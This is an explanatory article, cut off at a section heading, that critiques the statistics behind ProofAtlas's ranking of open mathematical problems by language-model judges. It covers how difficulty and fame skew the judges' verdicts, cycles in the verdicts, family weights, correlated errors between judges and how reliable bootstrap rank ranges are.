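The models' ratings of interest followed difficulty much more closely than people's did. In reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the R² between interest and difficulty was about 0.9 or higher, reaching 0.96 for OpenAI's o3, compared with 0.47 in people. These figures exaggerate the difference. Mishra and colleagues calculated R² for each human participant and then averaged the results, but the models' figures use repeated answers to each problem, which evens out random variation and usually raises R². The same calculation gave only 0.41 for one small model, Mistral 7B, so it does not always produce high values.

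Most models also failed to reproduce the spread of human opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn a model's distribution into the human one. By this measure, two random halves of the human sample were 9.5 points apart, while the models' distances from the human distribution ranged from 12.4 points for Mistral 7B to 21.9 for o3. Pooling certain models brought the distance down to the human level. The models also varied less in their reasons. People used the whole scale when asked how much each of several factors matters, while most models chose only one or two of the possible answers in 50 attempts.

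When a model's answers vary too little, a ranking can exaggerate the gap between problems. If mathematicians split 60 to 40 over which of two problems matters more, the Bradley-Terry gap is about 0.4. If a model gives the majority's answer all ten times, the gap is about 3, even after the analyst adds half a win to each side. The order is right, but the ranking hides how divided mathematicians are.

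Mishra and colleagues used contest problems, which have known answers, and none of their participants took part as research mathematicians. The models they used are also old by now. A puzzle can also be interesting without being important. The study therefore does not show that current models rank open problems by difficulty, but it gives a reason to check whether they do, because the mistake would be easy to miss. Hard problems that stay unsolved for decades often become famous, and many famous problems are important, so a ranking by difficulty or fame could look like a plausible ranking by importance.

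### Cycles

Verdicts can form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, even if the judge applies the same rule every time. Suppose it chooses whichever problem is ahead on more of the following three considerations:

| Problem | Fame | Centrality | Practical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Medium | Low |
| B | Medium | Low | High |
| C | Low | High | Medium |

Problem A beats B on fame and centrality, B beats C on fame and impact, and C beats A on centrality and impact. Suppose the judge compares each pair ten times and, because its answers vary randomly, each of these winners wins 7 to 3. Every problem then has ten wins and ten losses, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. It predicts that each pair will split 5 to 5, as if the judge had been choosing at random, even though the judge had a clear preference in every pair.

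Xu, Ruis and colleagues checked whether language models judging chatbot answers produced cycles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4-Turbo did this in about 4% of cases when the three chatbots clearly differed in quality, and in about 8% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo did it in 21–23% of cases, close to the 25% that random choices would produce.

Position bias causes some of these cycles. Showing each pair in both orders, instead of choosing one order at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies by 17–44%. In Zarei and colleagues' study of summaries, cycles made up at most 1.7% of the triples in which the judge picked the same winners in both orders. But in the worst cases, only 117 to 161 of 800 triples met that condition.

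Fewer cycles don't always mean better judgements. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning made pairwise judgements more accurate but also produced more cycles.

Cycles are easy to count when judges have compared every pair of the n problems. In any triple without a cycle, exactly one problem beats the other two. If problem i beats w_i others, it beats both others in w_i(w_i − 1)/2 triples. The number of cycles is the total number of triples, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, minus the sum of these counts over all problems. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) use this classical method and extend it to incomplete data by counting only triples in which judges compared all three pairs. If each of the 1,273 problems in the ProofAtlas pool met 20 random opponents, there would be more than 1,000 such triples, enough for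 a useful estimate.

Pokharel and colleagues had small language models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. The rate of cycles stayed roughly constant as the lists grew, whereas it should fall quickly in a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores. This is weaker evidence against the Bradley-Terry model than it seems, because the researchers made the shorter lists by sampling at random from the longer ones, and a random triple is just as likely to be a cycle in either. A better check is to simulate verdicts from the fitted scores and see whether the real data contain more cycles than the simulations. If so, the evaluator should report which problems are involved and consider ranking the problems separately on each criterion.

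### Testing judges on open problems

ProofAtlas does not say in its method note whether its judges saw each pair in both orders or whether it hid the problems' names. Researchers could still test the same models on its list without consulting experts, by changing an irrelevant detail, such as the order of a pair, and checking whether the verdict changes.

Benchmark designers could test for these errors on 200 pairs of problems, some close together in the ranking and some far apart. For each pair, they could vary the order of the problems, whether the names are included, which of two independently written descriptions is used, and whether the model is asked which problem matters more or which matters less. These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each question, or 3,200 answers per model, which would cost $32 at one cent per answer. The test would also show whether the errors interact,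 for example whether order matters more when the names are missing.

Removing a name does not always hide the problem. A model will probably recognize the Collatz conjecture from its rule, so the researchers should ask it afterwards to identify the problem. They also need a measure of fame, and Wikipedia data might serve as a rough substitute for access to the training text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that popularity scores from Wikipedia had an average correlation of 0.70 with internal signs of familiarity in 22 models. If verdicts shift towards less famous problems when names are removed, fame probably influenced the original verdicts. That influence is not always an error, since a name can also help the model draw on real consequences described in the literature.

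Some comparisons between problems have a right answer, even though there is no answer key for importance in general. Polignac's conjecture says that every even number is the difference between consecutive primes infinitely often. The twin prime conjecture makes this claim only for the number 2. A proof of Polignac's conjecture would therefore also prove the twin prime conjecture, and should matter at least as much. A judge that rates the twin prime conjecture as more important is probably reacting to its greater fame.

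To test whether difficulty unduly influences judgments of importance, the researchers could ask the models separately which problem in each pair is more important, which is harder and which is more famous. The most revealing pairs would match an obscure or easier-looking problem that has many consequences with a famous, difficult one that has few. Research mathematicians would have to answer the same questions. Some link between importance and difficulty is expected, and only a comparison with their answers could show whether the link is too strong in the models.

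## Weighting judges from different model families

ProofAtlas combines verdicts from four families of language models, each from a different developer. Verdicts from OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude models have a weight of 1.00, those from Z.ai's GLM models 0.95, and those from DeepSeek's models 0.90. ProofAtlas calls these weights "modeling choices, not measured probabilities of correctness".

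### What the published weights do

The usual way to apply such weights in a Bradley-Terry fit is to multiply each family's verdicts by its weight. If a_f is the weight of family f, and w_fij is the number of times its judges preferred problem i to problem j, the program maximizes

L(s) = Σ a_f × w_fij × [s_i − ln(exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))]

where the sum runs over all families and all ordered pairs of problems. Ten DeepSeek verdicts at 0.90 then have the same effect as nine verdicts at full weight. ProofAtlas may apply its weights differently.

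If each family produced the same number of verdicts, the four weights would give the families almost equal shares of the total. But suppose the site collected 10,000 verdicts each from OpenAI and Claude, and 40,000 each from GLM and DeepSeek because those models were cheaper to run.

| Family | Weight | Share with equal numbers of verdicts | Share with 10,000, 10,000, 40,000 and 40,000 verdicts |
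|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.00 | 26.0% | 10.6% |
| Claude | 1.00 | 26.0% | 10.6% |
| GLM | 0.95 | 24.7% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek | 0.90 | 23.4% | 38.3% |

In the second case, the two families with the lowest weights have 79% of the influence, which can easily change a result. Suppose the OpenAI and Claude judges prefer problem X to problem Y 70% of the time, while the GLM and DeepSeek judges prefer Y 70% of the time. X narrowly wins with 50.8% of the weighted total when the families give equal numbers of verdicts, but loses with 38.5% when the numbers are unequal. If all four weights were 1.00, X's share would be 50% in the first case and 38% in the second, so the published weights have little effect in either case.

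Xu and colleagues also note that the number of comparisons acts as a weight in their own ranking formula. ProofAtlas's method note doesn't give the number of verdicts from each model family, so readers can't work out how much each family influenced the ranking.

An evaluator can remove the effect by dividing each family's weight by its number of verdicts. But if one family gave 100 verdicts and another gave 10,000, each verdict from the first would then count 100 times as much as one from the second, and a few odd answers from the first could move a problem far up or down the ranking.

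### Weights based on accuracy

If someone knew how often each judge was right, they could calculate the best weights. Suppose several judges vote on which of two answers is correct, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the judges make their errors independently. A vote from a judge who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should count

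ln(p / (1 − p))

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this rule to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. The rule gives a judge who is right 90% of the time a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time a weight of 0.41, so the first counts 5.4 times as much. It takes six of the less accurate judges to outvote one of the more accurate ones. A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

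The rule applies to votes on questions with a correct answer, so its weights aren't directly comparable with those in a Bradley-Terry fit, but it shows roughly how small the differences between the ProofAtlas weights are. If a judge with a weight of 1.00 were right 80% of the time, a judge with a weight of 0.90 would be right 77.7% of the time. Detecting that gap with reasonable confidence would take about 2,500 test questions for each judge. Nobody could have measured it for judgments of importance, which have known correct answers only in a few special cases.

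Estimated accuracies can also produce extreme weights. If a judge happens to get all ten of its test questions right, its estimated accuracy is 100%, and the rule gives it an infinite weight. In practice an analyst would have to pull such estimates towards the average, and the result would depend on how far they were pulled.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating how reliable judges are when nobody knows the right answers. A program first treats the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct and calculates how often each judge agrees with it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to judges who agreed more often, and recalculates each judge's reliability from the new answers. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

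Researchers have since combined this idea with the Bradley-Terry model. In 2013 Xi Chen and colleagues introduced Crowd-BT, a method for ranking items from the judgements of online workers. As *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains, it gives each worker k a reliability η_k between 0 and 1. The worker follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability η_k and reverses its verdict otherwise:

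P(k prefers i to j) = η_k × P(i beats j) + (1 − η_k) × P(j beats i)

If problem i has an 80% chance of beating problem j under the model, a worker with a reliability of 0.9 prefers problem i 74% of the time. A worker with a reliability of 0.5 picks each problem half the time whatever the scores are, so that worker's choices provide no information about the scores. The program estimates the scores and the reliabilities together.

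Both methods treat agreement as a sign of reliability. This makes sense if the judges err independently, because two judges are then more likely to agree when they are right. But judges also agree when they share an error. Suppose four judges compare 100 pairs of problems. On 60 pairs, all four correctly choose the more important problem. On the other 40, three judges choose the more famous problem and only the fourth chooses the more important one.

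| Judge | Actual accuracy | Accuracy measured against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first three | 60% | 100% |
| The fourth | 100% | 60% |

A program that starts from the majority's answers rates the first three judges as perfect and gives the only accurate judge the least weight. Repeating the steps doesn't help because it produces the same answers.

### Scale calibration

ProofAtlas states that its model includes "calibration across model families" but does not explain how this works. The phrase probably refers to scale calibration, which puts the preferences of different judges on a common scale. This differs from probability calibration, which means that claims a model makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time.

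Model families may need scale calibration because some give more decisive verdicts than others. Suppose problems A and B differ in importance by the same amount as C and D. Judges from one family compare only A with B and choose the more important problem 90% of the time, while judges from another family compare only C with D and do so 60% of the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model then puts A and B 2.20 apart but C and D only 0.41 apart, although the two gaps should be equal.

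The factor that Xu and colleagues add for each judge k corrects this. It acts as a slope, γ_k:

P(k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k × (s_i − s_j)))

A judge with a slope near zero answers almost at random. In the example, the first family's slope would be 5.4 times the second's, and both pairs would get the same gap. But the program can estimate the slopes only if the families have also judged enough of the same problems.

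The slopes adjust the scale and also act as weights, because a verdict from a judge with a larger slope provides more information about the scores. For two closely matched problems, the information is proportional to the square of the slope, so a judge with twice the slope counts four times as much. If ProofAtlas uses slopes like these, they could easily matter more than the published weights.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues used two judges they considered strong and six they considered weaker to compare chatbots. The fitted slopes ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. Slopes also differed within the Qwen family, where Qwen3-235B's was 2.844, twice that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. A single weight per family would hide this difference. ProofAtlas's method note doesn't give model versions, so its "OpenAI" verdicts, for example, may come from one model or from several of very different ability.

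Learned slopes seem to improve rankings. In the mixed-quality experiment, they raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference came from the same kind of model fitted to more data, which favours the method. Moonshot AI also made both of the judges with the largest slopes, so they may partly have confirmed each other. A better test used 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes was 0.996 with learned slopes and 0.970 without.

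Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, found a smaller gain with a similar method. Eight small open-weight models compared summaries of news articles, and the researchers measured the rank correlation between the resulting rankings and human scores:

| Method | Average rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Crowd-BT | 0.484 |
| Bradley-Terry, all judges equal | 0.494 |
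| Bradley-Terry with a learned slope for each judge | 0.505 |
| Best single judge (Gemma-2-9B), without the others | 0.504 |

Eight judges with learned slopes therefore did no better than the best judge alone, although nobody could have identified that judge without the human scores. The slopes correlated more strongly with the judges' consistency (about 0.90, measured by how rarely a judge's preferences formed cycles) than with their quality (0.72, measured by how well a judge's ranking matched the human scores). A judge that always prefers the more famous problem would be biased but perfectly consistent. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without ground truth their method can't distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

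A slope also can't represent a judge who ranks the items in a different order. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one programming expert and two general judges. Answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but contains a fatal bug. The expert prefers A 62% of the time, and each of the general judges prefers it 15% of the time. A therefore wins 31% of all comparisons, and the pooled ranking puts B first. All three judges have the same slope relative to the average ranking, so learning the slopes doesn't change the result. A similar problem could arise in mathematics if one model family understood a specialized field much better than the others.

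### Errors that families share

The main argument for using several families is that their errors should partly cancel out. How far they do depends on the correlation r between the judges' errors. If n judges are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one judge. The average is therefore as precise as that of

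n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges, which statisticians call the effective sample size. If r is 0, four judges count as four. If r is 0.6, they count as 4/2.8, or about 1.4. Adding judges helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than 1.7.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine models from seven families. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single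 model. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

A second test was closer to ranking problems, because the models chose the better of two chatbot answers. The correlation rose to 0.44, and the nine judges counted as two independent ones. If judgements of importance had the same correlation, four judges from four families would count as about 1.7. This is a rough figure, because the correlation for importance could be higher or lower, and nobody can measure it directly without an answer key.

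Choosing models from different families helped little. In the sentence test, the average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60) and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59). When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.9, apparently because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions.

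Other studies find that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that replacing weak judges with strong ones may improve the individual judges but make the panel less diverse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, but the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

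Even when families do differ more, the benefit may be small. The chance that two judges are both wrong depends on their error rates p₁ and p₂ as well as on the correlation:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges are each wrong on 20% of questions and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of questions. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, whereas lowering both error rates to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) observed much the same with 15 open-weight models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false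 claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. An evaluator asks two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "A matters more than B" and "B matters more than A". At most one can be true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The number of such cases is the minimum number of shared errors. If both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, and both also accept the true one in six of those pairs, the test finds six shared errors and misses four. Two judges that always favour the famous problem never contradict themselves, so the test would miss this bias altogether.

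Better weights cannot do much about shared errors. If all four families overrate a famous problem by 0.5, any weighted average of their scores will also be 0.5 too high. Weights can help when some families share more errors than others. Suppose all four families are equally reliable, but the errors of two have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and none with those of the other two. The most precise average then gives each of the first two a weight of 0.625 and each of the others a weight of 1. This adjustment is much larger than any in the ProofAtlas weights.

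Kohli found this kind of weighting unstable, as it beat a simple majority vote on one dataset and did worse on another. In the main sentence test, the Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly below the majority vote's 72.0%. Weights based on measured accuracy reached 72.2%, but they used the correct answers. Across four datasets, Dawid-Skene and the accuracy-based weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

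### Which models to combine

An evaluator can also choose which models to include. Mishra and colleagues tried this with their 12 models' ratings of how interesting contest problems are. They pooled the ratings within each of the 4,083 possible groups of two or more models and measured how closely the spread of the pooled ratings matched the spread of human ratings.

The best small group contained three models from the Mistral family and OpenAI's o3. Adding more models tended to make the match with people worse. Mishra and colleagues think this is because models from the same family are too similar to add much diversity, but that doesn't fit well with a best group made up mostly of Mistral models. Most of the remaining models may just have matched people less well.

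The selected panel included o3, although o3 had the worst individual match of all 12 models. Weights based on individual match would have given it the least influence. It presumably helped because its ratings differed from the Mistral models' in a useful way. A judge's value can therefore depend on the other judges in the panel, which a fixed weight for each family doesn't account for.

With 4,083 groups and only 18 problems, some group was bound to match the human ratings well by chance. Mishra and colleagues checked for this by choosing the best group on four-fifths of the problems and testing it on the rest. Its average distance from the human ratings was 9.1 points, about the same as the distance between two random halves of the human sample. But the best group changed depending on which problems they used to choose it. The result supports using human ratings to choose a small panel,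 but it does not support using these four models in particular.

### Equal weights, learned weights and separate rankings

Equal weights are reasonable without evidence that one family judges importance better than another. They are easy to understand, and no one can adjust them to favour a particular result. But they mean little unless each family gives a similar number of verdicts on similar pairs, so the evaluator should ensure this too. The ProofAtlas weights are so close to equal that the same defence and condition apply to them.

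Learned weights make more sense when some judges are clearly noisier than others, for example when a panel includes both small and large models. Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that learned weights help most when comparisons or judges are scarce. The families must have judged enough of the same problems for the program to compare them. The evaluator also needs an outside check, such as a few hundred pairs judged by mathematicians, because a judge may get a high weight just by sharing the majority's bias.

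If families disagree about the order of the problems, a separate ranking for each family is more informative than any average. For example, if GLM and DeepSeek rank a problem about 50th and the other two families rank it about 450th, a combined rank near 250 matches none of the four. However, each separate ranking uses only about a quarter of the verdicts, so its random errors are about twice as large. As a compromise, Yu and colleagues offer a statistical model that estimates a common ranking along with each judge's systematic departures from it. It needs repeated comparisons from every judge, which language models can provide cheaply.

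ProofAtlas could test how much the weights matter by refitting its ranking with equal weights, with equal total influence for each family, and with each family left out in turn. In Kohli's main test, removing one of the nine judges even raised the accuracy of the majority vote in six of nine cases. Nobody can tell whether leaving out a family makes a ranking of open problems more accurate, but the site could publish how many of the 500 problems drop off the list each time. If leaving out one family removed 100 problems, readers would know that a fifth of the list depended on that family's verdicts.

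## What the uncertainty range around a rank covers

ProofAtlas publishes a range of ranks for some entries, alongside the rank. For example, a problem ranked 300th might have a range of 265 to 335. The range shows how much the rank depends on which comparisons happened to be in the data. It does not cover errors that all the comparisons share.

### The bootstrap

The most direct way to find out how much a rank varies by chance would be to collect a new set of comparisons many times over. The bootstrap imitates this with the data already available:

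1. List the pairs of problems that the judges compared, each with all its verdicts. Draw pairs at random from the full list until there are as many draws as pairs. Some pairs come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Refit the ranking model to the verdicts on the drawn pairs.
3. Record every problem's rank.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times.
5. Sort each problem's recorded ranks and cut off the extremes. With 1,000 refits, a 95% range leaves out roughly the 25 best and the 25 worst ranks.

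ProofAtlas based its ranges on 1,000 "successful grouped-pair bootstrap fits". "Grouped-pair" presumably means that all the verdicts on a pair stay together, as in step 1. Verdicts on the same pair often share an error, such as a misreading of one of the two descriptions. Suppose judges compare each pair ten times, and the correlation between their errors on a pair is 0.6. By the formula for effective sample size, the ten verdicts are then equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent ones. Drawing verdicts one at a time would treat them as ten independent verdicts, making the range about 2.5 times too narrow.

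The word "successful" suggests that some fits failed. One possible reason is that a random draw can leave a problem without any comparisons. This would happen in about 5% of draws for a problem that judges had compared with only three others, but almost never for one compared with 20. ProofAtlas's method note doesn't give the number of failed fits or the percentage that its ranges are meant to cover.

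### Why neighbouring ranks are hard to separate

If problem A's score is 0.1 above problem B's, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison. For two problems this close, the gap estimated from n independent comparisons has a standard error of about 2/√n. A common minimum for calling a difference real is twice its standard error. A gap of 0.1 meets that minimum when the standard error is 0.05, which takes about 1,600 comparisons.

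Neighbours in a long list are usually much closer than that. If the scores of the 1,273 problems in the ProofAtlas pool were evenly spaced over 10 points, the top problem would almost always beat the bottom one, but neighbours would be only about 0.008 points apart. Separating two neighbours would then take about 260,000 direct comparisons.

Indirect comparisons can replace direct ones. Comparing A and B m times each with a third problem of similar strength gives as much information about the gap between A and B as m/2 direct comparisons. With 50 such problems, each compared 32 times with A and 32 times with B, the number of direct comparisons needed for a gap of 0.1 falls from 1,600 to 800, and with 100 such problems no direct comparisons are needed.

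Comparing two problems through 100 other opponents takes 6,400 comparisons, while comparing them directly takes 1,600. But the indirect comparisons also help to rank the opponents. Comparing every pair in the pool 1,600 times would take 1.3 billion comparisons. About 2 million would give roughly the same precision if each problem had 3,200 comparisons with a variety of closely matched opponents. More would be needed if the opponents were poorly matched.

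The table shows roughly how wide a 95% range would be for a problem ranked 300th, again assuming evenly spaced scores and closely matched opponents.

| Comparisons per problem | Verdicts in total | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12,730 | 190–410 |
| 200 | 127,300 | 265–335 |
| 2,000 | 1,273,000 | 290–310 |

Halving the range takes four times as many comparisons. Real scores are probably closer together in the middle of the list than at the top, which would make the ranges wider in the middle.

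Uncertainty about individual ranks doesn't always make a total unreliable. Leech and colleagues counted 90 "top 500" problems in OpenAI's October release. If the 35 problems just inside the cutoff changed places with the 35 just outside it, and AI had solved 18% of both groups, that count would typically change by only about three, although it would be much less certain whether a particular problem belongs in the top 500.

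### Near ties

The bootstrap can understate the uncertainty in ranks when scores are almost equal. Suppose ten problems are equally important, and one comes first by luck. Most refits reuse many of the verdicts that put it there, so it will usually stay near the top of the group even though the ten have no correct order. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022), which ranks academic journals, warns that ranges from simple re-ranking are too narrow in such cases. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap methods for ranks altogether.

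Hall and Miller are less pessimistic in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009). They found that when the ranges are particularly long, the standard bootstrap gets the order of magnitude of their length right, but not the exact length. A published range of 265 to 335 is therefore good evidence that the rank is uncertain by dozens of places, but its endpoints are only approximate.

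An analyst can instead build the range from score gaps, by counting how many problems are clearly above a given problem and how many are clearly below. If 200 of the 1,273 problems are clearly above and 900 clearly below, the rank must lie between 201 and 373. But this relies on 1,272 gaps, and if each had a 5% chance of error, about 64 would be wrong on average. A simple correction is to raise the threshold for a clear gap from 2 standard errors to about 4.1, which makes the ranges much wider. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) instead uses simulated comparisons to choose a threshold that works for all the relevant gaps together.

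Ranges built from gaps can also be reliable despite some error in the intervals for those gaps. In simulations for *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024), a paper about ranking political parties, bootstrap intervals for the gaps contained the true gap too rarely, yet the resulting ranges for the rank were reliable. A rank depends only on which item in each pair is higher, not on the size of the gap. The simulations used vote shares, so they don't establish how well the method would work for comparisons by language models.

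### Errors that all the refits share

Every refit uses verdicts from the same judges, so a bias they all share affects every refit. Suppose a famous problem's true score is 0, but every judge treats it as if it were 0.5. More comparisons will then narrow the uncertainty range around 0.5, even if the analyst knows the opponents' scores exactly.

| Comparisons | 95% range for the score | Contains the true score of 0? |
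|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.8 to 1.8 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.1 to 0.9 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 | No |

With the evenly spaced scores from before, a bias of 0.5 would move the problem up about 64 places. A badly written description can have a similar effect on a single problem, which may lose votes in every pair it appears in. Keeping the verdicts on each pair together doesn't help, because the same error affects different pairs.

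The refits also use the same definition of importance, prompt, family weights and pool of problems. ProofAtlas states that its ranges describe "uncertainty in the ranking comparisons", which is accurate but easy to misread. A range of 40 to 60 means that similar comparisons by the same judges, under the same rules, would probably rank the problem between 40th and 60th, not that it is probably between the 40th and 60th most important problem in mathematics.

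Changing the weights or leaving out some problems requires only a new fit to the existing verdicts, but testing another prompt or definition requires new verdicts. Resampling the model families would be less useful, because four are too few to estimate how much a different set of judges would change the ranking.

### When a rank changes but the score does not

A problem's rank is one more than the number of problems with higher scores, so it also depends on how the compilers divide mathematics into problems. For example, ProofAtlas has one entry for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which FrontierMath Erdős splits into three conjectures. If ProofAtlas did the same and the three had similar scores, every problem below them would drop two places, even if no judge changed a verdict.

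A near-duplicate has the same effect. ProofAtlas puts its entries on the abc and Szpiro conjectures, two closely related statements in number theory, into one family. Its test for crowding counts each family once, so it would remove one of the two entries and move everything below it up a place. But the test depends on how ProofAtlas defines the families. The site lists the corona problem, a question about bounded functions of several complex variables, once for the unit ball and once for a shape called the unit polydisc. The test would keep both because ProofAtlas treats them as separate families. ProofAtlas also doesn't merge families just because one problem implies another.

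Ranking related problems separately is reasonable, since solving one may leave the other open. However, a reader can't tell from the rank alone whether the 100 problems ahead of a given problem represent 100 different ideas or 80. Publishing the ranks from the crowding test as well would help.

Duplicates can do more harm in rankings based on average win rates than in Bradley-Terry rankings. A problem rises in a win-rate ranking if someone adds many slightly weaker copies of it, because it wins most of its comparisons with them. In a Bradley-Terry ranking, copies should change the scores only if the model fits the verdicts badly. For example, a problem that does unusually well against number theory problems would gain if more of them were added.

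*Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on ranking chatbots by human votes, describes a version of the model whose intervals remain valid when the verdicts form cycles. Those intervals cover the score that best summarizes an item's results against a particular mix of opponents, so the score can still change if the mix does.

### Removing a handful of comparisons

Bootstrap refits drop comparisons at random. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues instead asked how few comparisons someone would have to remove to change the top of a leaderboard if they chose the most influential ones. Their method estimates how much each comparison contributes to the gap between two models, removes those that contribute most, and refits the Bradley-Terry model to check the result. The method may miss some rankings that could be changed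 this way, but the refit confirms any change it reports.

On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost both votes to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because a vote changes a score more when the result is further from the ranking model's prediction. A loss to an equal opponent differs from the prediction by 0.5, and a loss to an opponent with almost no chance of winning differs by nearly 1.

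In another set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, judged by language models, removing nine of 49,938 verdicts also changed the leader. MT-bench, which compares six models on 80 carefully designed questions, was more stable. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 40 of 2,400 verdicts when language models were the judges. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's questions and expert annotators may explain its stability, but the small number of models may also have helped, since the gaps between models tend to be wider when there are fewer of them.

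If removing two votes can reverse the order of two models, the models were practically tied, and rank ranges that reflected the uncertainty would have shown both as first or second. But Huang and colleagues found that removing a few votes could also change leaderboards that rank models by their bootstrap intervals. In some cases, a model was no longer the sole leader.

A ranking of open problems is probably more fragile at most ranks because it has many more items. If 57,477 verdicts were spread over 1,273 problems, each problem would appear in about 90. Removing one loss to an equal opponent would then move a problem up about three places in the evenly spaced example. The first few places may be more stable if a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis wins nearly all its comparisons.

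The test would need two changes to work for problems. Removing one of ten identical verdicts on a pair does little, so the test should remove whole pairs. It should also look for larger changes in rank. The 500th and 501st problems are almost certainly nearly tied, so removing a few comparisons could probably swap them, which reveals little. If removing a few comparisons could move a problem by 100 places, readers should not trust its rank. The test would take little compute. Huang and colleagues' original version took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 comparisons between chatbots.

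### What to ask of a published ranking

The first things to check are how many comparisons each entry has and how many different pairs they cover. Two hundred verdicts on 100 pairs usually give more information about a problem's place than 200 verdicts on five pairs. *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2021) constructs ranges that are shorter for items with more comparisons, and a published ranking should show the same pattern. According to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboards reweights the data to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly. Reweighting can correct the imbalance without adding the missing information about those models.

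A reader can also ask for refits under other reasonable choices, such as equal family weights or one entry per problem family. If a problem's bootstrap range is 265 to 335 but equal weights put it at rank 420, the choice of weights affects its rank more than sampling error does, and the published range understates the uncertainty.

Exact ranks are also often more precise than the data allow. Koucký and Rozhoň offer their problems in theoretical computer science as nested sets of 50, 100 and 200, and Epoch AI uses four tiers. Such groupings help only if they are wide compared with the uncertainty ranges around the ranks. With ranges of 35 places on either side, any problem ranked between about 15th and 85th could fall inside or outside a top 50. A site that wants to publish a top 500 could instead report how often each problem made the list in the refits. A problem that made it in 990 of 1,000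 refits has a secure place, while one that made it in 520 is there almost by chance.

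## How solutions are checked and turned into scores

Evaluators can usually determine whether a proposed solution is correct, whereas a ranking of problems by importance can only summarize opinions. To check a solution, they run a verifier program, have Lean check a formal proof, or ask expert referees to read a written one. The choice of method affects which problems a benchmark can include and which correct solutions get no credit.

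| Check | What it accepts | How a wrong solution can pass | How a correct solution can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier program | A concrete object, such as a matrix or a formula | The test has a loophole | The program has a bug or can't handle the object |
| Lean | A formal proof of the conjecture or of its negation | The formal statement differs from the intended one | The solver has the right argument but can't write it in Lean |
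| Expert referees | Any written proof | The referees miss a gap | The referees misunderstand the argument |

### Verifier programs

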